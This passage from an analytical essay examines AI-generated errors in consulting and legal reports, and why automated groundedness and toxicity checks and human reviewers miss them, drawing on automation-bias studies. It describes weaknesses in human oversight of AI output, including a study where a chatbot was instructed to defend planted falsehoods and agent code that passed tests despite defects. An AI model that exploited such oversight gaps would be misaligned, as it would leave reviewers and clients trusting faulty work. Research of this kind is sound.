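Other large firms have had similar trouble. EY retracted a study in May 2026 over false footnotes and other errors. Paoli's *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (2025) describes a health report for a Canadian province that attached real researchers' names to fake studies. PwC's marketing reports contained hallucinations, according to The Irish Times' *PwC published 'thought leadership' reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026). In November, Cawley's *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (2026) reported an accusation that an Accenture paper had as many as 15 fictitious citations and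 case studies.

Outsiders found the errors in the Deloitte, Sullivan & Cromwell and KPMG documents. These cases don't show that internal review rarely works, because a firm has no reason to announce an error it catches before publication. They also give a skewed picture of which errors are common, because an outsider can find out that a cited book doesn't exist but would need the firm's own files to find out that a report left something out. Omissions and one-sided framing could be more common than invented sources and still rarely make the news.

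### What firms report about their own errors

Surveys could in principle give a better idea of how common these errors are. The most relevant one comes from Macabacus, which sells software to finance teams. In *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, Randall (2026) reports that 62 percent of respondents believed an AI-generated error had reached a client or internal decision-maker in the past year, while the other 38 percent were confident that none had.

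The headline overstates this result. The respondents were individuals, not firms, and the recipient could have been a colleague. Many respondents were also guessing. Randall writes that 46 percent of the 62 percent chose "probably, but no one noticed". That would be 29 percent of all respondents, leaving 33 percent who presumably knew of an error. If the figure is instead 46 percent of all respondents, only 16 percent presumably knew of one. Macabacus surveyed its 75,000 users, but the article doesn't give the number who replied or the full wording of the question.

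According to Randall, 85 percent of respondents spend at least half an hour checking AI-generated models and content before sending them to a client. Only 23 percent of firms had what Macabacus considers comprehensive guardrails, including accuracy checks and a structured review. Macabacus has an interest in this result because its customers are the market for such guardrails.

The sample is clearer in a survey that the research company Censuswide ran for IBM, which sells AI governance software. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, reports that the survey covered 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Four in five said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the previous year, and 40 percent of those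 organisations had changed their AI governance policy or framework in response.

"AI-related incident" is a broad term that could cover a security breach or a system failure as well as a faulty report. The title of IBM's announcement, *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026), refers to escalation. A high figure isn't necessarily bad news, because a firm can escalate only the errors it notices.

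Executives can trust AI while knowing that it makes mistakes. *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that 26 percent of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that reached the board or people outside the firm. Two days later, the headline of *1 in 4 Execs Admit Financial Reporting AI Errors* (O'Bannon, 2026) mentioned only external audiences. If both articles describe the same survey, as seems likely, O'Bannon's headline presented errors that may have stopped at the board as errors that reached external audiences. Neither headline names the sponsor or the sample, and without them the figure shouldn't be used to estimate an error rate.

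Compliance teams that skip checks on AI outputs are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine, according to Hodge (2026), in *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report*. This correlation could arise even if checking made no difference, so it doesn't show that the skipped checks led to the fines.

Suppose 100 firms have understaffed compliance teams and 100 have well-staffed ones. Regulators fine 40 percent of the firms with understaffed teams and 5 percent of the others, whether or not the teams check AI outputs. The understaffed teams are also more likely to skip the checks.

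| Teams | Skip checks | Of these, fined | Do checks | Of these, fined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understaffed | 80 | 32 | 20 | 8 |
| Well staffed | 20 | 1 | 80 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 33 | 100 | 12 |

Teams that skip checks are 2.75 times as likely to be at a fined firm (33 percent against 12 percent), but making them all check might not prevent any fines. A regulator may have issued a fine before the team used AI, or for something unrelated to it. People who admit skipping checks may also be more willing to admit a fine.

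Skipped checks may well cause some fines. To show this, researchers would need to know which outputs nobody checked, what was wrong with them, and whether the regulator penalised the firm for those errors.

### Checking a text against its sources

A defender of automation could reply that a toxicity check was never meant to do all this and that firms can add other checks. The main one is a groundedness check, which tests whether the source documents support the text. The software splits the text into claims and searches the sources for the passages most relevant to each. A model then classifies each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed. The software can flag individual claims, or the whole text if too few claims are supported.

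Automated source checks would have helped in some of the cases above. A check that compared KPMG's sentence about Greater Manchester with the press release cited in its footnote should have flagged the sentence. Deloitte's staff had given the AI a list of sources, so a simple comparison of that list with the finished footnotes could have exposed books that weren't on it. GPTZero used an automated search to find the errors in KPMG's report, after whatever review KPMG did had missed them.

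However, a groundedness check can't catch errors in the documents it checks against. Deloitte's staff asked the AI to shorten a summary of a court case. If the longer summary had already been wrong, the check would have passed the error, and a reviewer could have found it only by consulting the court's own records. False reports also become sources. According to GPTZero, several industry publications and a Czech newspaper have cited KPMG's findings. An AI-generated text that repeated their articles faithfully would count as grounded.

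Some tools check only that a cited source exists, not whether the document describes it accurately. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a brief in a Delaware court that attributed invented quotations to earlier decisions. The lawyers had used AI to revise the brief and had not verified the citations. Their corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. A search for the case names would have found nothing wrong.

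Totals are also difficult to check, because no single complaint shows how many the bank received. A search for relevant passages therefore can't confirm whether card complaints rose or fell. The software has to count them, or the bank has to include a reliable table of monthly totals among the sources.

A groundedness check can also pass a bad causal claim. If one customer wrote that the new app had broken her card payments, the sources support the sentence "The new app caused problems with card payments," even though one customer's guess is poor evidence. A one-sided document can pass if its quotations are all genuine but come only from satisfied customers. A document that leaks a customer's account balance can pass if the balance matches the customer's file.

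The check also makes mistakes. If a long report makes 200 claims, 10 of them unsupported, and the check catches 90 percent of unsupported claims but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, it will raise an average of nine correct flags and nine or ten false ones. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of the ten unsupported claims is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

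Firms can fill some of the gaps with more software. Pattern matching can find account numbers, and a classifier can block requests on topics outside a tool's purpose. To catch omissions, a model can list the sources' main points and check whether the summary covers each one, but someone has to decide what counts as a main point. Given 2,000 complaints, a model that ranks topics by frequency would put a common complaint about a fee near the top and a single customer's report of seeing another person's statements at the bottom.

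## Does a passed check make people read less carefully?

When the manager at the imaginary bank sees that the complaint summary passed the toxicity check, she can conclude that it probably contains no abusive language. She may also conclude that the summary is probably sound in general, including its figures, but that doesn't follow from the pass.

People can easily draw the second conclusion without noticing. A pass may appear as a tick or only as the absence of a warning, and neither shows what the software didn't test. If the manager knows the check uses a language model, she may assume it would have reported any glaring error.

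*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Shin gave four language models 64 radiology scenarios, each describing a lung nodule and a separate, dangerous finding. When told to report everything significant, the models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time. When told to work up the nodule in detail, GPT-4o mentioned it in 8 percent of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 percent. A model told to look for abuse could likewise fail to mention a false total.

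*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes several ways a person can miss a problem because a tool gave no alert. The person may search less, so the manager never opens the complaints database. She may see the problem but take the missing alert as evidence against it, so she notices the remark about older customers and decides it must be acceptable. Or she may want stronger evidence before acting than she would without the tool, so a slightly odd trend no longer prompts a phone call. Timing her reading would detect only the reduced search, since in the other cases she may read every word.

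False alarms can also cause reviewers to miss problems, even when they don't trust the check too much, because dealing with false alarms takes time and attention. A reviewer who spends the morning clearing harmless texts the check flagged has less time for the texts that passed.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a passed toxicity check makes people at work miss more errors in AI-generated text. A simple experiment would give reviewers the same documents with the same known errors, tell a random half of them that the documents had passed the check, and compare how many errors each group caught. For now, the claim that a pass makes people read less carefully relies on analogy with studies of news headlines, flight simulators and medical images.

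The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" about AI risks in general, in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The dilemma is milder for a firm with a toxicity check, because telling reviewers what the check covers takes almost no effort.

### Headlines without a warning

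After the 2016 US presidential election, Facebook began marking some false news stories as disputed by fact-checkers. Fact-checkers can't examine everything, so they might have found an unmarked story to be true or never seen it. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) asked whether readers would give unmarked stories the benefit of the doubt.

They began with a model of a reader who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. She starts with beliefs about how likely a headline is to be true, how likely fact-checkers are to have examined it, and how often fact-checkers make mistakes. Suppose she thinks that half of all headlines are true, that fact-checkers have examined 40 percent of them, and that they never make mistakes. Out of 100 headlines, 50 are false, and 20 of these carry a warning. Of the 80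 without a warning, 50 are true, so she now gives an unmarked headline a 62.5 percent chance of being true.

Let *p* be the share of headlines that are true, *c* the chance that fact-checkers examined a headline, and *e* their error rate. The chance that an unmarked headline is true is *p*(1 − *ce*) / [*p*(1 − *ce*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*(1 − *e*))]. This is higher than *p* whenever fact-checkers examine some headlines and are right more than half the time. But if they also mark the headlines they find to be true, 30 true and 30 false headlines in the example remain unmarked, and the reader's estimate returns to 50 percent.

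The same reasoning applies to the bank's check. A pass should make the manager more confident about the language, but it should not change her confidence in the figures, as long as wrong figures are about as common in passed documents as in flagged ones. If she thinks the check might also cover accuracy, then by Bayes' rule she should also become more confident in the figures. That inference would be valid, but it would rest on a mistaken belief about what the software does.

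Pennycook and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 5,271 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for paid online tasks, rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw a "disputed" label on six of the false headlines, and the other saw no labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the label lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. The average rating rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines without a label, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. These effects are small, perhaps because many people overlooked the label. The researchers asked some of the participants who had seen labels about the unlabelled headlines, and 21.5 percent said that fact-checkers had verified them.

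In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. The warning was much more obvious this time, with the word "FALSE" in red across the picture. One group saw this stamp on 12 of 16 false headlines. Another group also saw a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of 16 true headlines. When only the "FALSE" stamp was used, it cut willingness to share a false headline from 29.8 to 16.1 percent. The table gives the results for headlines with no stamp.

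| Headlines without a stamp | No stamps on any headline | Some "FALSE" stamps | Some "FALSE" and some "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When "FALSE" was the only stamp in use, people became more willing to share unstamped headlines. Adding "TRUE" stamps removed this effect and slightly reversed it, because it was then clear that nobody had checked the unstamped headlines. The share of participants who believed that unstamped headlines had passed a check fell from 38.3 to 16.0 percent.

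It was reasonable to trust the unstamped headlines more, because in the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true, compared with half of the whole set. The harm came from the added trust in the four unstamped headlines that were false.

Whether warnings do more good than harm depends on how many false headlines carry one. If a warning lowers belief in a false headline by *w* and the lack of one raises it by *i*, the two effects balance when a share *i* / (*w* + *i*) of false headlines have warnings. Pennycook and colleagues put this share at about a third, which matches the results of their second experiment, while those of the first imply about a quarter. A toxicity check that flags 70 percent of toxic texts is well above both shares. But it flags no wrong numbers, so any trust it adds to them only does harm.

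In these experiments, though, the warnings and the participants' judgements both concerned truth, whereas the manager applies a result about language to figures. Experiments with labels on AI-generated images come closer to testing this mistake. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. A label on an AI-generated image made people less likely to believe the post, even when its claim was true, so a label about the image affected their judgement of the claim. When only some of the images had labels, the unlabelled ones seemed more authentic, but here the labels and the judgement both concerned authenticity.

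*Implied Authenticity Effect* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) found the same pattern with Instagram-style posts in Germany. Labels reduced the perceived authenticity of AI-generated images by about 0.27 standard deviations, and the effect on unlabelled images was about a fifth as large. An effect that small would be hard to notice in one reviewer's work. No one in these experiments had to search a document for errors, so the results are evidence about what people infer from a missing warning, but only indirect evidence about how carefully they would read.

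### Simulated flights

Research on automation in aircraft measures vigilance more directly. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. The system's reliability either stayed constant (high or low) or switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the switching one. When watching for malfunctions was the only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, whatever the system's reliability.

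A toxicity check is more like the constant system, since it passes nearly every business document. A manager who reads an AI summary between meetings is more like the participants who had other work to do. If the analogy holds, a passed check should do less harm when the reviewer has no other task. But reading a gauge takes only a glance, while checking a report against its sources may take an hour, so office reviewers are probably more tempted to skip the work.

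*Does automation bias decision-making* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without an automated aid. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, gives the fullest account of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft while watching several gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could miss events and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

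The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. Elsewhere the report gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65 percent, which doesn't match 2.44 misses, but the gap between the groups is large either way.

The students with the aid underestimated its reliability. On average, they estimated that it announced 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments tended to miss more events. This suggests that a firm's reviewers could know that a check is fallible and still treat checking as the software's job.

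The students with the aid did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the others, because its help with the other events outweighed its failures. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) nevertheless treated the experiment as a cause for alarm about modern cockpits. For the bank, a toxicity check would have no such offsetting benefit with wrong figures, because it never helps anyone find them.

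The NASA report also describes an attempt to fix the problem, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. The students missed an average of 1.85 out of six unannounced events, and Skitka found that neither a second person nor training about automation bias reduced that number. A prompt to "verify" made no difference either, but it could hardly have helped with these events because it appeared only when the aid announced something. The training did reduce how often students obeyed a wrong instruction from the aid, from 3.84 to 2.59 times out of six.

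Experience may not prevent complacency either. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, finds it in both experts and novices and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Computer-aided mammography provides evidence from professionals whose task resembles reviewing AI output. The software marks areas of a breast X-ray that may contain cancer, much as some tools highlight doubtful passages in AI text. A trained reader then decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

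In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 readers judged 60 cases with the software's marks. Thirty of the women had cancer, and the researchers had deliberately chosen many cancers that the software missed. The readers did so badly that the researchers wondered whether the cases were too hard, so they had 19 other readers judge the same cases without the software. The table shows how often each group recalled women with cancer.

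| What the software had done | Readers who saw its marks | Readers who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas (11 cases) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 cases) | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays. Excluding those six, readers who saw the software's output recalled 33 percent of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54 percent for readers who did not.

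The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, so some of the difference may come from the readers. The group with the software did nine percentage points worse even on cancers the software marked correctly, though this was not statistically significant. That group also recalled fewer healthy women, as we would expect if its readers were less inclined to recall anyone. But the gap was 21 points for visible, unmarked cancers, more than twice as large, so the lack of marks probably did mislead them.

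The readers also had good reason to trust an unmarked image. All of them had taken part in an earlier trial of the software, where each set of 60 cases had only one or two unmarked cancers alongside 6 to 11 unmarked healthy cases. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and nobody warned the readers about the change. They may have learned a sensible rule that no longer worked for the new cases. A firm's reviewers could have the same problem if a vendor updates a check without notice, or if the firm starts using it on much longer documents.

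Another mammography study, described in Patient Care Online's *Mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer*, found a smaller effect. When radiologists used the software, their detection of visible masses it had not marked fell from 37.4 to 30.1 percent, while their detection of marked masses stayed at about 83 percent. Their overall detection of cancers that appeared within a year hardly changed, at 63.2 percent without the software and 62 percent with it. A firm that looked only at its reviewers' average performance could miss such a drop.

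Newer AI systems may state that they found nothing, which is closer to a visible pass. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* tested the same radiologists on chest X-rays with and without AI, so differences between groups of readers can't explain its results. The radiologists missed 2.7 percent of abnormal cases on their own. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, they missed between 20.7 and 33.0 percent. Without AI, they also wrongly flagged 51.4 percent of normal cases, so they were already unusually ready to report a problem, which left a lot of room for a negative AI result to change their answers.

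It may matter whether a firm displays a pass or just shows no warning. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, had 152 people without medical training search mammograms for cancers. In two of the four experiments, a message appeared only when the software suspected cancer. In the other two, every image had a message, such as "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Absent". People missed more cancers when every image had a message, and their misses depended more on whether the software had flagged the image. The experiments had no group without software, so they can't show how much harm either design did. If the result carries over to documents, reviewers would miss more problems if every passed text had a green tick than if passed texts were left unmarked.

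This seems to conflict with the headline experiment, where marking the verified items solved the problem. But the "TRUE" stamps were always right, and they helped because readers could tell that the remaining headlines were unchecked. "Cancer Absent" was sometimes wrong, and a pass on an inaccurate summary can mislead in a similar way. A label such as "language screened, facts not checked" might avoid both problems, but it would need to be tested.

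Bad advice misleads experienced readers less than inexperienced ones, but their accuracy still drops sharply. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The radiologists saw a specific wrong answer, which is probably more misleading than the absence of a warning.

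*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who came after a human first reader with those who came after AI. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI. Reviewers might therefore read less carefully after a colleague's approval than after a passed software check.

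People can also rely too much on a tool and still be better off with it. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers went along with the AI on 70 percent of the problems it missed. Yet AI assistance raised their score on a standard measure of distinguishing normal from abnormal findings from 68.9 to 90.0 percent.

The medical studies are a good guide to how reviewers may handle toxic passages that a check misses, because in both cases the software is meant to detect what the reader is looking for. They are a weaker guide to factual errors, which a toxicity check isn't designed to detect. A reviewer who understands this may keep checking figures as carefully as before, but one who doesn't could do worse than the radiologists, whose tool was at least sometimes useful for their task.

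### How a useful check can let more errors through

Suppose that 2 percent of a firm's documents are toxic and 10 percent contain a factual error. With no automated check, the firm's reviewer catches 80 percent of each, so 0.40 percent of all documents are toxic ones that get through and 2 percent are ones that get through with a factual error. The firm then buys a toxicity check that stops 70 percent of toxic documents. The table shows what happens if the reviewer's catch rate falls as a result. All the numbers are invented, and the last column ignores the few documents that the check stops.

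| Arrangement | Reviewer's catch rate | Toxic documents that get through | Documents with factual errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 80% | 0.40% | 2% |
| Check, same vigilance | 80% | 0.12% | 2% |
| Check, some loss of vigilance | 60% | 0.24% | 4% |
| Check, severe loss of vigilance | 30% | 0.42% | 7% |

In the last row, the check has made even toxicity slightly worse, and more than three times as many factual errors get through. The firm might not notice, because its records would show that the check stopped 140 toxic documents in every 10,000, which looks like a success.

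Let *s* be the share of toxic documents that the check stops, *r*₀ the reviewer's catch rate without the check, and *r*₁ the reviewer's catch rate on documents that pass it. The share of toxic documents that gets through is 1 − *r*₀ without the check and (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*₁) with it. The check therefore lets more toxic documents through if *r*₁ is below (*r*₀ − *s*) / (1 − *s*), which is one third in this example. If the check stops at least as many toxic documents as the reviewer used to catch, it cannot let more through, even if the reviewer catches none of the rest.

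The check stops no factual errors, so any fall in the catch rate from *r*₀ to *r*₁ lets through an additional *r*₀ − *r*₁ of all the factual errors present. At a catch rate of 60 percent, the firm releases 0.16 percentage points fewer toxic documents and 2 percentage points more documents with factual errors. The firm benefits overall only if a toxic document does at least 12.5 times as much harm as a factual error. A racist letter to a customer could be that much more harmful than a wrong date in an internal memo, but it is unlikely to be that much more harmful than a false trend that leads the bank to move staff away from card payments.

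A fall from 80 to 30 percent is steeper than most of the experiments suggest. In Skitka's flight experiment, the share of unannounced events that students noticed was about 39 percent lower with the aid than without it. In the mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues, the difference for visible, unmarked cancers was also about 39 percent. The same proportional fall would lower the reviewer's catch rate from 80 to 49 percent. About 0.31 percent of documents would then be toxic and get through, down from 0.40 percent, but the share that get through with factual errors would rise from 2 to about 5 percent. If the analogy holds for factual errors, a firm should expect less toxicity and more mistakes.

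The example also assumes that a reviewer is equally good at catching the toxic documents that the check stops and those that it misses. In practice, the check is likely to stop the obvious ones. Suppose that, working alone, the reviewer caught 95 percent of the toxic documents that the check would stop and 45 percent of the rest, for an average of 80 percent. With the check in place, only the harder ones reach the reviewer, so the catch rate for toxicity falls to 45 percent even if the reviewer is just as vigilant. The share of documents that are toxic and get through is then 0.33 percent, compared with 0.12 percent in the table, so the check helps much less than in the original example. The lower catch rate would also look like complacency to anyone who didn't know that the documents had become harder.

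### Reading less for a good reason

A reviewer can be right to put less effort into a document because it passed. In the example, the check reduces the share of toxic documents among those that reach the reviewer from 2 percent to about 0.6 percent. An hour spent looking for insults will now find less than a third as many, so it makes sense to spend some of that hour on something else. But the chance of a factual error is still 10 percent, so a reviewer who also puts less effort into checking the figures because the document passed is being complacent.

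Alberdi and colleagues, in their 2009 article, cite Moray's objection that the word "complacency" blames operators when the fault often lies in the tool. They also cite Wickens and Dixon, who argue that busy people may knowingly depend on an imperfect aid to save attention for other work. A missed error doesn't show that a reviewer was complacent, because even one who divides her time perfectly will miss some. To call her complacent, her firm would need to know how likely the error was, how much harm it could do, how long it would have taken to find, and what she did with the time instead.

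A firm may also have told the reviewer to work this way. If the bank allows ten minutes for each summary and measures her on volume, she can't compare many complaints with the summary, whether or not it passed the check. Skipping the complaints may be the best use of her ten minutes. The bank would then be accepting more wrong summaries, probably without realising it, and training her to be more vigilant would achieve little.

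Even when it's sensible to read less carefully for offensive language, doing so can let other errors through, because people don't read separately for each kind. Before the bank had a toxicity check, the manager might have read every summary slowly to catch offensive language, and noticed that a reported fall in card complaints didn't fit the angry calls she remembered. If she now skims because the language is almost certainly fine, she loses that chance, even though she never decided to check the figures less carefully.

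## How well do people catch what automated checks miss?

Even a reviewer who reads every word can miss errors. Some of the best evidence comes from doctors who, much like Jessica, approve drafted replies. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), who gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians dealt inadequately with the errors, and physicians sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited.

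The first range appears to cover each faulty draft separately. If so, the catch rate was between 25 and 35 percent. Some physicians must also have edited a faulty draft and left the error in, so a record of an edit doesn't prove that anyone checked the facts. Three quarters of the physicians nevertheless considered the drafts safe.

People may be no better at catching errors when they can question the model. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people use a chatbot instructed to give false information and defend it if challenged. The participants summarised a 700-word article about sneezing, for which the chatbot supplied 11 errors, and planned a trip to Copenhagen, for which it supplied 20, such as wrong admission prices. They also ranked objects by their usefulness for surviving on the moon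 or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. They had 15 minutes for each task.

The participants ranked the objects significantly worse with the chatbot than on their own. For the other two tasks, the researchers counted how many of the planted errors remained in each person's answer. They report the spread of these scores, not an average catch rate. The scores are also an imperfect measure of vigilance, because someone who wrote a very short summary would have repeated few errors even without noticing any.

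The study is more useful on how people worked. On the trip plan, people who kept many errors pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while those who kept few pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the result. People who kept few errors in their summaries tended to read the article before using the chatbot. Doubt alone did not protect anyone. In the ranking task, some participants suspected a mistake and asked the chatbot that had made it, and one reported that "it convinced me".

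### Thirty-six programmers and a passing test

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) closely followed reviewers to see where their checking failed. They asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent, a program that carries out work with little step-by-step direction. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automated test in two, and passed the test despite a defect in the other two. The researchers had told all participants that the test covered only basic functions.

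Participants fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had a result. The table shows how far they got with these defects.

| Stage reached | Hidden defects (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automated test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

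They fixed the other two without a targeted test. The biggest loss came between the first two rows. Many people did check, but they reran the example they had been working with or asked the agent to check its own code, and neither was likely to expose the defect. In one task, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have shown this at once, because the balance should have been zero. Rereading the bank's complaint summary for sense is similarly unlikely to expose an error, and a manager would learn more by counting the card complaints in each of two months.

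Participants who missed a defect were usually confident anyway, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of these cases. Time was a better guide to whether they had found the defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on average when they found it and 5.8 when they didn't, though they may have spent some of the extra time fixing it. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of hidden defects and beginners fixed 17 percent, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

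Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people missed small but important errors when reviewing a long record of an agent's steps. The researchers then designed a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With this display, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

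### A warning under the text box

Reminding people that AI makes mistakes, which would be many firms' first response to these results, made little difference in one study. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested 186 medical students. Each student read three cases, chose between two diagnoses, and then saw an argument for the other diagnosis attributed to ChatGPT. Half the students, chosen at random, also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9 percent of the time with the warning and 15.3 percent without it.

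The title claims somewhat more than the trial can support. The researchers made every case ambiguous, so a student who switched wasn't necessarily accepting an error. Students in both groups also gave the advice unusually little weight, which left little reliance for the warning to reduce. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio is wide, from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have halved the odds of a switch or doubled them.

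Other research gives little reason to rely on such warnings. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of how people handle false AI answers and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. They describe an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which 400 people got AI advice while answering logic questions and estimating quantities in images. A standing disclaimer and two other measures reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally didn't improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad, and someone who distrusts every answer equally will reject correct ones too. Warnings about particular answers look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians reasoned better when each recommendation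 came with an accuracy rating.

### Errors are rare

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. The students knew in advance what share was cancerous. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous cells on average. When cancerous cells were more common, students missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms.

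This is partly sensible. If one cell in ten is cancerous and a particular cell looks equally like either kind, "healthy" will be right nine times in ten, so someone who wants to be right as often as possible should choose it. But that isn't usually a firm's goal. In this example, "cancerous" is the better choice if a miss does more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm.

Adding reviewers didn't help when the researchers took a majority vote among one, three, five or seven students. At 10 percent, the miss rate rose with the number of votes. Suppose each reviewer catches a given error with probability *p*, independently of the others. A majority of three catches it with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. At the students' average of 48.9 percent, a majority of three would catch 48.4 percent. A firm could avoid this by acting on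 any single objection instead of a majority, but it would get more false alarms.

Sorting cells is mostly a matter of judgement, whereas comparing a total with a database gives a definite answer. How rare errors are should therefore matter less once a reviewer makes the comparison, though it may strongly affect whether she makes it at all. In the programming study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that one success is enough to restore trust.

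The catch rates above may therefore not apply to ordinary work, where errors can be much rarer. Two thirds of the programming tasks and 4 of the 18 replies to patients contained errors. A firm with errors in one of every fifty documents should probably expect its reviewers to catch a smaller share of them.

### Fluent text looks competent

AI-generated text rarely has the spelling mistakes that prompt readers to check a document more closely, and a model writes false sentences as smoothly as true ones. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six invented cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT. The researchers put serious errors into ChatGPT's recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. NEJM Clinician reports that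 this half reasoned significantly worse, although only about 70 percent consulted ChatGPT.

The trial shows that well-written errors mislead trained people, but not that the good writing is the reason, since both groups read equally fluent text. Medical researchers often suspect that fluent writing makes errors harder to catch, but *Augmentation or erosion* found no direct test of this in the research it reviewed.

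An experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues summarise, comes closer to answering this question. It varied whether an AI answer came with an explanation. People relied more on answers that had one, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when sources were cited or the explanation was inconsistent. An explanation makes an answer feel complete, even when the reader has no source to check it against. The bank's summary had this problem because it opened with a confident paragraph and listed no complaint numbers.

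### Volume outruns time

Generative AI has made writing much faster than checking. Tate and Yang describe the consequences for reviewers in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, which draws on a panel of industry speakers at Victoria University of Wellington. The author used to do about 80 percent of the work on a report and the reviewer 20 percent. Tate and Yang now put the author's share below 20 percent, because someone with no expertise in the subject can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes. An expert then needs hours to correct it. Some reviewers cope by letting problems through, and when others resign, the reviewing may fall to junior colleagues who trust AI more.

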